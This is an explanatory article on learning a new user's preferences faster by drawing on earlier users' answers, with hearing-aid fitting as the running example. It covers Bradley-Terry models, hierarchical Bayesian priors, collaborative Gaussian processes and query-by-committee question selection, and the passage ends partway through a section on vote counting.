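# Using a community's preference data to learn a new user's preferences faster

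## Why is it slow to learn one person's preferences from scratch?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what a person likes from their choices. Hearing-aid fitting is a standard example. A hearing aid has adjustable numbers, called parameters, that control how much it amplifies each band of frequencies, how strongly it suppresses noise and much else. Somebody has to choose these values for each wearer. *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a microphone can record the incoming sound, but no instrument can record the right settings. Those settings differ between people and between places, such as the car and the living room.

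De Vries, Dijkstra and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence-based hearing aid algorithms*, counted about 140 parameters in a typical hearing-aid design. If each could take only five values, there would be 5^140 combinations, or around 10^98. Manufacturers fix the vast majority of parameters at an average value, and the dispenser personalizes fewer than ten, according to Onderzoek met Mensen's *Personalization of Hearing Aids through Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2008), an entry in a Dutch register of research on human subjects. Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, write that nearly half of hearing-aid users report that they are not satisfied with their fitting.

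The usual way to learn a wearer's preferences is through pairwise comparisons, in which the wearer hears the same sentence under two settings and says which sounds better. Each comparison is easy, but it takes many to identify a preference. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023) studied a single parameter, the maximum strength of noise reduction, at ten settings. Each of the 30 listeners made 180 comparisons in a session of about an hour and a half, which the researchers judged too many for a clinic. After 70 comparisons on the same kind of parameter, de Vries and colleagues could place the preferred value near 7 decibels, but 8 decibels was still a good candidate.

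Learning a person's preferences takes longer when there are more parameters to set. In *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multi-band Bayesian Machine Learning*, Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2024) adjusted amplification in five frequency bands with eight levels each, which gives 32,768 combinations. An earlier method from the same group allowed only three levels per band and still took about 200 comparisons and an hour of the listener's time.

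People also contradict themselves. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) measured how often in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*. They played pairs of speech clips to 29 people with hearing-aid experience, changed the amplification in the second clip, and asked whether it was better, worse or no different. They tested each adjustment ten times and counted a judgment as reliable if at least seven of the ten answers agreed. The median listener judged 67% of the adjustments reliably with two-second clips and 75% with clips of four or six seconds. Longer clips make answers more consistent but also lengthen the test, and even then the median listener was unreliable on a quarter of the adjustments.

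### Utility and noisy answers

To learn from such answers, a system needs a model of how a person arrives at them. Most models start from a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes more. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) gives two conditions under which a person's preferences fit such a function. The first is that the person never prefers both *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*. The second is that if the person prefers *a* to *b*, then for any third option *c*, they prefer *a* to *c*, or *c* to *b*, or both. Nobody can observe the utility function directly, so the system has to infer it from the person's choices.

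Real listeners break these conditions, as the repeated trials show. The common repair is to suppose that the person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever seems higher at that moment. If the error follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed relative of the bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(a) - U(b))}}$$

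Suppose setting *a* has utility 2 and setting *b* has utility 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the listener chooses *a*, so a listener who prefers *a* will still choose *b* about 27 times in 100. Only the difference in utility matters, so utilities of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Equal utilities give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the result is a similar model called the probit model, which Ni and colleagues use. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) note in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* that the two models give similar predictions for pairwise comparisons.

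### What ten answers can teach

A system cannot store a separate utility for each of 10^98 settings. Instead, it describes each option by a list of features, such as the remaining hiss and the voice distortion in a processed sound, and assumes that the option's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Learning a person's preferences then means learning the weight vector, *w*.

Before any answers arrive, the system holds a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *w*. After the answers arrive it holds a posterior, the same distribution revised in their light. Bayes' rule connects them:

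$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(w) \times \prod_j P(\text{answer}_j \mid w)$$

The system multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value of *w* by the probability of the user's answers given that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer.

A listener might have a single weight, either +1 (likes stronger noise reduction) or −1 (dislikes it), and the system starts by giving each value a probability of 0.50. It offers two settings whose noise reduction differs by one unit. A listener with weight +1 picks the stronger setting with probability 0.73, and a listener with weight −1 picks it with probability 0.27. One vote for the stronger setting therefore raises the probability of +1 from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. If the third vote is for the weaker setting, the probability falls back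 to 0.73. After ten votes, seven for the stronger setting and three for the weaker, it is 0.98.

So ten noisy answers can settle the direction of one weight fairly well, but not of forty. Each comparison depends on *w* only through one combination of the weights, which is set by the difference in features between the two options. Ten comparisons therefore depend on at most ten combinations. If the prior is Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), at least thirty other independent combinations stay exactly as uncertain as before the first question. Analyzing the ten answers more carefully does not help with those thirty; only more answers or a narrower prior would.

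We can quantify the shortage using entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, while a choice that will go one way with probability 0.9 has 0.47 bits because it is easier to guess. If we know nothing about the signs of forty unrelated weights, we have 40 bits of uncertainty. Ten perfectly reliable answers could remove at most 10 bits. Answers that are right only 73% of the time carry about 0.16 bits each, so ten of them remove at most about 1.6 bits.

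Some methods do learn quickly from one person alone, by keeping the problem small or assuming some structure in it. *Perception-Based Personalization of Hearing Aids Using Gaussian Processes and Active Learning* (Nielsen, Nielsen and Larsen, 2015) needed only 10 to 20 comparisons, but for at most four parameters. *Sample-Constrained Black Box Optimization for Audio Personalization* (2025) reports that clinics play about seven tones and interpolate between them. Interpolation performed quite well in that paper's experiments, which searched a space of 4,000 dimensions, because hearing loss tends to be fairly even within an octave. Ni and colleagues needed only 28 comparisons, taking under ten minutes, because they assumed that a listener's preference in one frequency band does not depend on the others. All eight of their hearing-impaired subjects preferred the result to the standard prescription.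 The evidence for the assumption itself is weaker, since it came from simulated listeners who always preferred the setting closer to a fixed target.

Learning a person's preferences from scratch can work if they are willing to answer many questions. Outside audiology, *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) reports a system that learned individual tastes in vibration feedback over 40 rounds of questions per person, then predicted 92.3% of the choices it had not seen.

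### One person as one task

Other people's answers are another source of structure, one based more on observation than on assumption. In machine learning, a task is a single learning problem with its own data. Here each task is to learn one person's preferences, and multi-task learning means using data from some tasks to help with others. Birlutiu and colleagues applied the idea to 32 listeners, 14 with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, each of whom had already made 576 comparisons of processed sounds. Hardly any patient in a clinic would make that many, but once a group of volunteers has done so, the system can use the answers from these earlier users, the community, to help learn the preferences of each new user.

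De Vries and colleagues had proposed splitting the work in much the same way two years earlier. In what they called communal fitting, the system uses the listening tests of all other patients to learn how people with a given hearing profile tend to respond. Personal fitting then adjusts that typical response to the individual patient. They expected this to save a lot of time with each patient, but the one listening test they reported, of 70 comparisons, started by assuming that every candidate value was equally likely.

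Houben and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible gain. Their 30 listeners fell into three groups, who preferred no, medium or strong noise reduction. A clinic needs far fewer answers if it only has to decide which group a patient belongs to. In a simulation, 10 to 20 comparisons placed most of the listeners in the two extreme groups almost without error. Those in the middle group were harder to place, and for five of the 30 listeners the chance of a correct placement stayed below one half. The groups and the test answers came from the same people, so a newcomer might well take longer to place.

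### Choosing the questions

A system can also get more from each answer through active learning, which means choosing each question based on how much the system expects to learn from the answer. In the version relevant here, the system has a fixed pool of candidate questions, such as pairs of recordings prepared in advance. It scores every question in the pool, asks the one with the highest score, updates the posterior with the answer, and scores the remaining questions again. Active learning is usually compared with a system that picks questions from the same pool at random.

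Houben and colleagues drew questions at random in their simulation, and they point out that this wastes some of them. Once a listener has chosen no noise reduction over the strongest setting six times, a seventh or eighth repetition is unlikely to add anything. A common way to avoid such questions is to score each one by its information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior. The question whose answer is hardest to predict may have no information gain. If two recordings sound identical to the listener, the answer is a coin flip, with a full bit of entropy, but it provides no information about the weights.

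A system can also use active learning to decide when to stop asking questions. For recommendations based on many users' ratings, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003) propose in *Active Collaborative Filtering* that the system ask only while the expected benefit of another answer outweighs the delay and mental effort involved.

### Two uses for the community's answers

The system can use earlier users' data both to set its starting estimate and to choose its questions. Instead of starting with a prior that treats all weight vectors as about equally plausible, it can start with a community prior, which a hierarchical model learns from the earlier users. This prior is already narrow wherever those users resemble one another. There is little point in asking a question that earlier users all answered the same way, because a new user will probably give the same answer. If earlier users disagreed,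 the answer shows which of them the new user resembles. The Committee criterion therefore treats the earlier users as a committee and looks for the questions on which its members disagree.

The usual measure of that kind of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares two probability distributions, *p* and *q*, by the formula Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), and it is zero only when they are equal. If one earlier user would choose option *a* with probability 0.9, while the group as a whole is split evenly, the user's divergence from the group is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

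A system can use community data to form its starting estimate of a new user's preferences, to choose which questions to ask, or both. For example, it could start from the community's preferences and ask random questions, or start with no assumptions about the new user and ask questions that earlier users answered differently. A misleading starting estimate distorts every prediction until enough answers correct it, while a badly chosen question wastes some of the user's patience but still provides real evidence about that user.

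The idea of combining a prior learned from similar people with questions chosen by how much their answers would improve the decision at hand goes back at least to Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), who suggested it for learning a person's utility function in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Boutilier and colleagues soon applied it to recommender systems, as did Jin and Si (2004) in *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*. Developers now use it to fit language models to individual users.

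## How do earlier users' answers become a starting point for a new user?

A hierarchical model gives each user a personal weight vector and assumes that all these vectors come from a common distribution. If a system can estimate that distribution from earlier users' answers, the distribution serves as a prior for a new user. *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, 2009) uses a Gaussian as the common distribution, which keeps the calculation simple enough to follow by hand.

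### One Gaussian for everyone

In a Gaussian over weight vectors, the mean vector μ holds a typical user's weights. The covariance matrix *C* describes how widely users' weights vary around that mean and which weights tend to rise or fall together.

The system observes the earlier users' answers, but not their weights. To estimate one user's weights well, it needs the prior, which it has to estimate from everyone's weights. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm handles this circularity by starting from a rough guess at μ and *C* and then alternating between two steps.

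In the E-step, the system takes the current μ and *C* as the prior and applies Bayes' rule to each earlier user separately. For user *j* this gives a posterior with mean *ŵ*ⱼ and covariance *Ĉ*ⱼ. In the M-step, the system re-estimates the shared mean and covariance from the posteriors of all *M* earlier users:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\pi + M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat{w}_j$$

$$C = \frac{1}{\tau + M}\left[\pi\,\mu\mu^{T} + C_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat{C}_j + \sum_{j=1}^{M}(\hat{w}_j-\mu)(\hat{w}_j-\mu)^{T}\right]$$

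It then returns to the E-step with the new values and stops when they no longer change. The final Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance *C*, is the new user's prior.

π (here an adjustable number, not 3.14), τ and *C*₀ come from a further prior, placed on μ and *C* to keep their estimates sensible when there are few users. A positive π pulls the mean toward zero, as if π extra users with zero weights had joined. *C*₀ is an initial guess at the covariance, and a larger τ shrinks the covariance estimate. In their hearing-aid experiments, Birlutiu and colleagues set π to 0 and τ to 1, so the shared mean was the plain average of the users' posterior means.

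In the formula for *C*, the sum of the *Ĉ*ⱼ measures the remaining uncertainty about each earlier user's tastes, and the final sum measures how much the users' estimated tastes differ from one another. Both are needed because, with only a handful of answers from each person, the estimates would all sit close to the current mean, and the final sum would be small even if people's tastes differed widely. Birlutiu and colleagues show that, apart from the terms contributed by the further prior, the M-step picks the single Gaussian closest in KL divergence to the mixture of all the individual posteriors by matching the mixture's mean and covariance.

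Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user's posterior is not exactly Gaussian, so the E-step has to approximate it. In her doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Pairwise Data*, Birlutiu (2011) added the answers one at a time and, after each one, replaced the resulting posterior with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. With an exact E-step, EM is guaranteed to reach a local maximum of the penalized likelihood. The approximation removes that guarantee, though she writes that the method usually works fine in practice.

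### An example with three earlier users

Suppose there is a single weight, which measures how much a user likes stronger noise reduction, and three earlier users, Anna, Ben and Chloe. To keep the arithmetic short, we summarize each person's answers with an estimate *y* of the weight and the variance *v* of that estimate. The estimate is 2 for Anna and 1 for Ben, each with variance 0.25. The estimate for Chloe is 3, with a larger variance of 1 because she answered fewer questions.

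The system starts with μ = 0 and *C* = 1, and uses π = 0, τ = 1 and *C*₀ = 1. With one weight, the E-step is a weighted average of the prior mean and the user's own estimate, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance):

$$\hat{C}_j = \frac{1}{1/C + 1/v_j}, \qquad \hat{w}_j = \hat{C}_j\left(\frac{\mu}{C} + \frac{y_j}{v_j}\right)$$

For Anna, this gives a variance of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and a mean of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Ben's mean is 0.8, also with variance 0.2. Chloe's own estimate has the same weight as the prior, so her mean is 1.5, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and her estimate of 3, with variance 0.5.

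The M-step averages the three means, which gives μ = (1.6 + 0.8 + 1.5)/3 = 1.3. For the variance, it adds the initial guess of 1, the remaining uncertainty of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the squared differences from μ, 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing the total of 2.28 by four gives *C* = 0.57.

| Earlier user | Own answers point to | Variance | Posterior mean, first round | Posterior mean, at the end |
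|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.94 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Chloe | 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.23 |

In the second round the prior mean is 1.3, so the system pulls each user's estimate toward 1.3 instead of zero. The estimates rise, the mean rises with them, and within ten rounds the values settle at about μ = 1.81 and *C* = 0.55. Each earlier user's answers also affect the others' estimates. Chloe's estimate ends at 2.23 instead of 3 because it rests on the least evidence, while Anna's has hardly moved from what her own answers indicated.

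Before a fourth person answers any questions, the system assigns a probability of about 99% that their weight on noise reduction is positive. Given two settings one unit apart, it predicts a probability of about 0.84 that they will prefer the stronger one, compared with 0.50 without the community's data. If the newcomer is indifferent to noise reduction and splits four answers evenly, the estimated weight falls from 1.81 to about 1.2, and after sixteen evenly split answers it is about 0.6. The prior loses influence slowly as the person's own answers accumulate, which is a disadvantage when the newcomer is unlike the community.

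Three users are too few to estimate the variance reliably, because nearly half of the final 0.55 comes from the initial guess *C*₀. With thirty users, that guess would contribute about 0.03.

### What the covariance adds

With more than one weight, the off-diagonal entries of *C* let the system use an answer about one attribute to learn about another. Suppose earlier listeners who disliked hiss tended to tolerate voice distortion, so that the two weights have a correlation of −0.8 and a variance of 1 each. Once the system knows a new listener's hiss weight exactly, the variance of their distortion weight drops to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even though they have answered no questions about distortion. Such correlations are a large part of how community data makes up for the shortage of answers.

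But estimating those correlations takes many people, because the covariance matrix of forty weights has 820 distinct entries. When π is 0, the term that measures disagreement among *M* users covers at most *M* − 1 independent directions, so thirteen earlier users can reveal at most twelve directions in which tastes differ. In the remaining directions, the prior depends on *C*₀ and on what remains uncertain about each user.

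The model of Birlutiu and colleagues has a great many weights, because it does not score a sound by summing up its features. It attaches a weight to each sound in the collection, and computes the utility of any sound *x* from its similarity to all of them:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\kappa(x, x_i)$$

The function κ, called a kernel, measures how similar two sounds are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical sounds and falls toward 0 as their features move apart. This lets utility rise and then fall, as it would for a listener who likes moderate noise reduction and dislikes both extremes. A weighted sum of the features themselves cannot represent that listener. A Gaussian distribution over the weights makes the utility function a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. In the thesis, Birlutiu found that the Gaussian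 kernel predicted listeners' choices better overall than a linear one.

### Does the shared prior help?

To test the prior on the hearing-aid data, Birlutiu and colleagues treated listeners with normal and impaired hearing as two separate communities. They left out one listener at a time, learned the prior from the rest of the group, and then gradually added the left-out listener's answers while predicting the remaining ones. They also ran the same model with a flat prior, which assumes nothing about the newcomer. The two models disagreed on only a minority of predictions, but in those cases the model with the learned prior was right significantly more often, especially after few answers. The gap closed as answers accumulated, as expected, since with hundreds of answers a listener's own data outweighs any reasonable prior.

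A simpler way to use the community is to pool everyone's answers and fit a single utility function, which Birlutiu also tested. It worked well for listeners with normal hearing, whose preferences were fairly similar, and badly for those with impaired hearing, whose preferences varied much more. It also failed to improve as the newcomer answered more questions. The 17 other hearing-impaired listeners had made 9,792 comparisons in total, and a few dozen more from one person make no visible difference to a model that weights every answer equally. In the hierarchical model, the 9,792 answers shape the prior, and the variance in *C* limits how much weight that prior has relative to the newcomer's own answers.

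### When users fall into types

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it represents a community badly if people's preferences fall into distinct groups. If half of the earlier users have a weight of −2 and the other half +2, the shared mean is 0, a weight that no user has. Houben and colleagues found something close to this among their listeners, who fell into groups preferring no, medium or strong noise reduction. Birlutiu separated the two hearing groups in the hearing-aid data by hand, and saw no reason to divide them further when she plotted the listeners' estimated weights.

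In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) use an algorithm to find several types of people in the population, each with its own mean and covariance for the utility weights. Given a person's stated utilities, the algorithm computes the most probable weights under each type, then picks the most probable combination of type and weights. The people in their data were patients deciding on prenatal tests. Each outcome combined the test taken, its result, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage and the chance of a later pregnancy. A shortcut was needed because even after simplification there were 66 outcomes, and interviewers got through about ten an hour.

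In older methods, researchers stored complete utility functions and tried to match each new user to one of them. This work began in 1998, but the papers only went online in 2013. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) had complete utility functions from 55 patients for a smaller version of the same decision, with 22 outcomes and 18 possible testing plans. They grouped patients by the plan that suited them, not simply by how close their utility values were. Their measure, utility loss, is how much worse off a patient would be, by her own values, if she followed the plan that is best for someone else.

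$$\text{loss}(u, u_p) = EU_u(\text{best plan for } u) - EU_u(\text{best plan for } u_p)$$

*EU*ᵤ is a plan's expected utility under the patient's own utility function *u*, and *u*ₚ is the other person's utility function. If her own best plan is worth 0.90 to her and the other person's best plan is worth 0.88 to her, the loss is 0.02. The loss is zero when the same plan is best for both patients, even if they value the outcomes very differently. Only four of the 18 plans were best for anyone in the data.

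The algorithm starts with each patient in her own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average loss between them. The representative of each finished group is the member whose best plan causes the others the least loss. The system then builds a decision tree to sort a new patient into a group, choosing at each branch the yes-or-no question that most reduces the entropy of the group labels. Each question is whether she prefers one outcome either to another outcome or to a gamble with fixed odds between the best and worst outcomes. In the two trees that Chajewska and colleagues printed, a teenager had to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five. A full interview would have required an exact value for each of the 22 outcomes.

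The tree's advice came close to that of a full interview. Losses were larger for 45-year-olds, for whom small differences in values more often change the best plan. But the researchers had only 55 complete utility functions, and the tree treats every answer as certain. If each answer is right nine times in ten, a patient who answers six questions has only a 53% chance of answering them all correctly. Answers are unreliable when a gamble's odds lie close to the patient's true value, so the researchers excluded questions where the stored patients' values had no clear gap between them.

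Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, objected that such a tree can assign the same person to different groups depending on the order of the questions. They proposed comparing everything the newcomer has said with every stored user at once, and using the closest user's preferences as a default. They defined the distance between two people as the probability that the two rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. For example, if one person ranks a blues pub first, then a film, then a basketball game, and another ranks the game first, then the pub, then the film, they disagree on two of the three pairs, so their distance is 2/3.

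A newcomer who has answered only a few questions has no complete ranking, so the system averages the distance over all the complete rankings that fit the answers so far. There are usually far too many to list, so the system draws a random sample. Ha and Haddawy tried the method on ten students' preferences over 50 films. As they replayed one student's answers, the set of closest matches shrank until it contained only that student's own record. This confirms that the distance works as intended, but the student was already in the database, so the test could not show how good a stranger's preferences are as a default. A film recommender described in *The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor* (2013) later used the same distance to complete its users' partial preferences. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) extended the distance to decisions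 with uncertain outcomes, using data from medical patients.

Matching a new user to the closest stored person discards everyone else, even when several others are nearly as close. With the Gaussian prior, the posterior keeps all the plausible candidates and weights them by how well they fit the new user's answers.

### Sharing through personal traits

All the methods so far place a newcomer by their answers, which means that at the very start everyone gets the same treatment. A system may know other things about people, such as their age or where they live. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010), built a model around such traits. They treat utility as one function *f*(*t*, *x*) of a person's traits *t* and an option's features *x*, and place a Gaussian process over it in which the covariance is a product of two similarities:

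$$\text{cov}\big(f(t,x),\,f(t',x')\big) = \kappa_t(t,t')\times\kappa_x(x,x')$$

If two people have a similarity of 0.9 and two kinds of sushi have a similarity of 0.8, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. What the first person thinks of the first sushi is strong evidence about what the second person thinks of the second. If the two people's similarity were 0.1, the covariance would be 0.08, and the same opinion would be almost no evidence. The model uses the earlier users' answers to learn how much each trait and each feature should count toward similarity.

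The system can therefore make an individual prediction for a newcomer before asking them any questions. If nobody in the data has similar traits, the covariances are close to zero and the prediction goes back to even odds.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the model on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan. They described each person by 85 numbers, covering gender, age and region, and trained on only 50 people at a time. According to the dataset's documentation, food preferences in Japan vary strongly by region, so this was a favorable test for a model that uses traits. With up to 16 questions per new user, the model's top recommendation came closer to the person's real favorite than those of two competing methods. But neither competitor used other users' answers the way this model did, and one didn't use them at all. The result is good evidence that using other users' answers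 helps, but much weaker evidence that traits are the right way to use them.

### Sharing a few preference functions

In 2012 Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, took an idea from recommender systems. They suppose that there are only a few basic patterns of taste, and that each person is a particular mixture of them. Write *g*ᵤ(*a*, *b*) for how strongly user *u* prefers option *a* to option *b*. Then

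$$g_u(a,b) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{u,d}\,h_d(a,b)$$

where the *h* functions are common to everyone and the weights *w* belong to the user. Suppose there are two shared functions, and for tuna against squid the first has the value 2 and the second −1. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 has a preference strength of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Under the probit model, which this team uses, that user picks tuna with probability 0.93. Another user, with weights of 0.2 and 1, has a strength of −0.6 and picks tuna with probability 0.27.

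The system learns the shared functions and the weights together from all the users' answers. It places a Gaussian process over each function so that similar pairs of options get similar values. With 20 shared functions, the system has only 20 weights to learn for a new user, however many options there are. The team used 20 functions throughout. The model still predicted well on artificial data they generated from only five functions, because the fitting method in effect switched off the extra functions.

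They also made a version in which people with similar traits tend to have similar weights, but a person's answers can still make their weights differ from those of people like them. In Bonilla and colleagues' model, two people with identical traits have identical utility functions, whatever they answer.

### The methods on the same data

Houlsby and colleagues compared five models on five datasets with 100 users each. One dataset was artificial, and the others were sushi rankings, film preferences from the MovieLens website, vote counts for political parties in the 2010 British general election, and measurements of heavy metals in the soil of the Swiss Jura. Only the sushi and film data record the tastes of individual people. The researchers trained each model on 20 comparisons per user (15 for the Jura data and 30 for the artificial data) and tested its predictions on comparisons left out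 of training. They repeated this with 25 random splits of the data. The table gives the share of wrong predictions, with training time in seconds in parentheses.

| Dataset | Shared functions | Shared functions with traits | Hierarchical prior | Trait-based model | Separate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.180 (9.5) | 0.162 (7.8) | 0.175 (22.5) | 0.157 (311.6) | 0.226 (0.9) |
| Sushi | 0.163 (4.3) | 0.171 (5.7) | 0.160 (20.0) | 0.266 (215.1) | 0.187 (0.8) |
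| MovieLens | 0.166 (4.0) | 0.182 (5.3) | 0.168 (19.4) | 0.302 (69.0) | 0.217 (0.6) |
| Election | 0.123 (12.4) | 0.199 (13.1) | 0.077 (20.9) | 0.401 (120.0) | 0.300 (0.9) |
| Jura | 0.153 (2.4) | 0.159 (3.8) | 0.153 (15.2) | 0.254 (88.5) | 0.181 (0.6) |

Learning from other users' behavior helped on every dataset. Compared with separate models, the hierarchical prior cut the error from 0.187 to 0.160 on the sushi data (about 14%) and from 0.217 to 0.168 on the film data (23%). The shared functions did about as well as the hierarchical prior except on the election data, where they made clearly more errors. They also trained faster, because the hierarchical model fits a utility function for every user, while the shared-function model fits only the shared functions and a short list of weights for each user. The difference in training time should grow with the number of users.

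The trait-based model was the most accurate on the artificial data, where the team had built in a link between traits and tastes. On all four real datasets, it did worse than ignoring the other users. Houlsby and colleagues explain that people with similar traits did not seem to have similar preferences in those datasets, so linking them spread misleading information. The two versions of their own model support this explanation, since they differ only in the use of traits, and adding traits raised the error on every real dataset. Traits did far less harm in their model, raising the error on the sushi dataset from 0.163 to 0.171, as one would expect when a person's own answers can override the traits. In the purely trait-based model they cannot, and every answer from someone with identical traits counts as if that person had given it.

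This result does not quite contradict the sushi result of Bonilla and colleagues. They measured how good the top recommendation was, not how many comparisons the model got right, and they did not test against a model that shares behavior across users without using their traits. But this result does suggest that their gain came from other people's answers and that using traits reduced it.

Houlsby and colleagues wrote their own versions of the hierarchical and trait-based models instead of running the original software. They used a different approximation method, which they expected to improve both models, and argued that this gives the fairest comparison of the underlying ideas. They describe the original hierarchical model as based on sampling, but Birlutiu and colleagues wrote that they chose deterministic approximations because sampling required too much computation. Still, Houlsby and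 colleagues had no reason to manufacture the result least favorable to their own model, which is that a competitor matched or beat it on most of the datasets.

The comparison also doesn't test users who have yet to answer anything, for whom a prior matters most. Every user in it had already given at least 15 answers. In the shared-functions model without traits, a new user's weights have a mean of zero, so the system first predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair, even if every earlier user preferred tuna to squid. The hierarchical prior has a mean learned from those earlier users, so it would favor tuna from the start.

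## How can earlier users act as a committee that picks the next question?

The community prior predicts a new user's answer to every question in the pool, but the system still needs a way to choose which question to ask. Query-by-committee, an active-learning method, chooses the question on which a group of models, called the committee, disagree most. Originally, the committee members were all guesses about the same target, but Birlutiu replaced them with models of other people.

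### Several guesses about one target

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced the method for a setting in which every answer is correct. Each answer rules out the hypotheses that contradict it, and the remaining hypotheses are called the version space. The most informative question splits the version space in half, because either answer then eliminates one half and gives one bit of information.

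Their simplest example is a guessing game in which a player finds a number between 0 and 1 by naming other numbers and hearing whether the target is higher or lower. Naming the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten questions shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length. If the player names numbers at random, more and more of them fall outside the remaining interval and provide no new information. After ten questions, the interval is still a sixth of its original length on average.

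The version space of a realistic model is too hard to measure accurately enough to halve, so Seung and colleagues sample it. The system draws a committee of an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space, then looks for a question that splits the committee evenly between two opposite answers. After it gets the true answer, it draws a new committee from the hypotheses that remain. A larger committee finds questions that come closer to halving the version space, but two members can be enough. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved that with two members the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions, as long as the information gain per question stays above some positive minimum.

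That result concerns long series of questions, and a new user answers only a few. Seung and colleagues also tested the method on perceptrons, which answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum, much as a perfectly consistent person would compare two options. When few questions had been asked per weight, the two-member committee chose questions that were hardly better than random ones, probably because all weight vectors were treated as equally probable at the start. Two vectors drawn that way disagree on about half of all questions, so their disagreement does little to identify a good one. A listener who gives ten answers about forty weights never leaves this early phase. A committee can be useful that soon only if its members agree on some questions from the start and disagree on others, as a group of real people usually does.

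### Disagreement is not uncertainty

Real answers contain errors, so no answer strictly rules out a hypothesis. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) handles this by drawing the committee from the posterior, in which hypotheses that fit the answers better are more probable. The members differ widely at first and become more similar as answers accumulate.

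They also explain why a system should look for disagreement and not just uncertainty. If a coin comes up heads 55% of the time, a single model's prediction of 0.55 looks equally uncertain whether it is based on ten flips or ten thousand. In a committee, all the members would predict about 0.55 after ten thousand flips, but after ten, some might predict 0.4 and others 0.7, so more flips would still improve the predictions.

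Argamon-Engelson and Dagan measured disagreement by vote entropy. Each member votes for the outcome it gives the higher probability, and the score is the entropy of the votes, scaled from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, used the members' probabilities instead of their votes, and averaged the KL divergence of each member's prediction from the committee's mean prediction. They also favored documents that resemble many others, so that each label would be useful for more than one document. With these changes, they needed less than two-thirds as many labeled documents as earlier committee methods.

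### Other people as members

Birlutiu's committee consists of the models that the system learned for earlier users, one per person. Their predictions differ because people have different tastes, whereas predictions in an ordinary committee differ because the answers so far don't fully determine a single person's preferences.

At the start of a session, a committee of earlier users' models is nearly the same as an ordinary committee. Ordinary query-by-committee samples its members from the new user's posterior, which is the community prior until the first answer arrives. The hierarchical model treats the earlier users as draws from that same prior, so their models are already a sample from it. After each answer, the system has to redraw an ordinary committee to fit what the new user has said, whereas the earlier users' models stay the same.

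A committee built from the earlier users' estimates alone will somewhat understate how much people differ, because the hierarchical model has pulled each estimate toward the shared mean. In the earlier example, the final estimates for Anna, Ben and Chloe have a variance of 0.17, while the prior's variance is 0.55. Some of that gap comes from the initial guess *C*₀, but more than half of it reflects the remaining uncertainty about the three listeners. Birlutiu learned the prior for her hearing-aid experiments from only 20 comparisons per earlier user, so the effect was probably not negligible there. Shrinking all differences in taste by about the same proportion does little harm to the ranking of questions, but the pull toward the mean can also hide differences that those 20 comparisons barely tested.

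### Counting votes

The simplest way to measure disagreement among earlier users is to count how they answered. For a question *q* with possible answers *c*, Birlutiu defines

$$\text{Vote}(q) = \max_c \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta(q, c; m)$$

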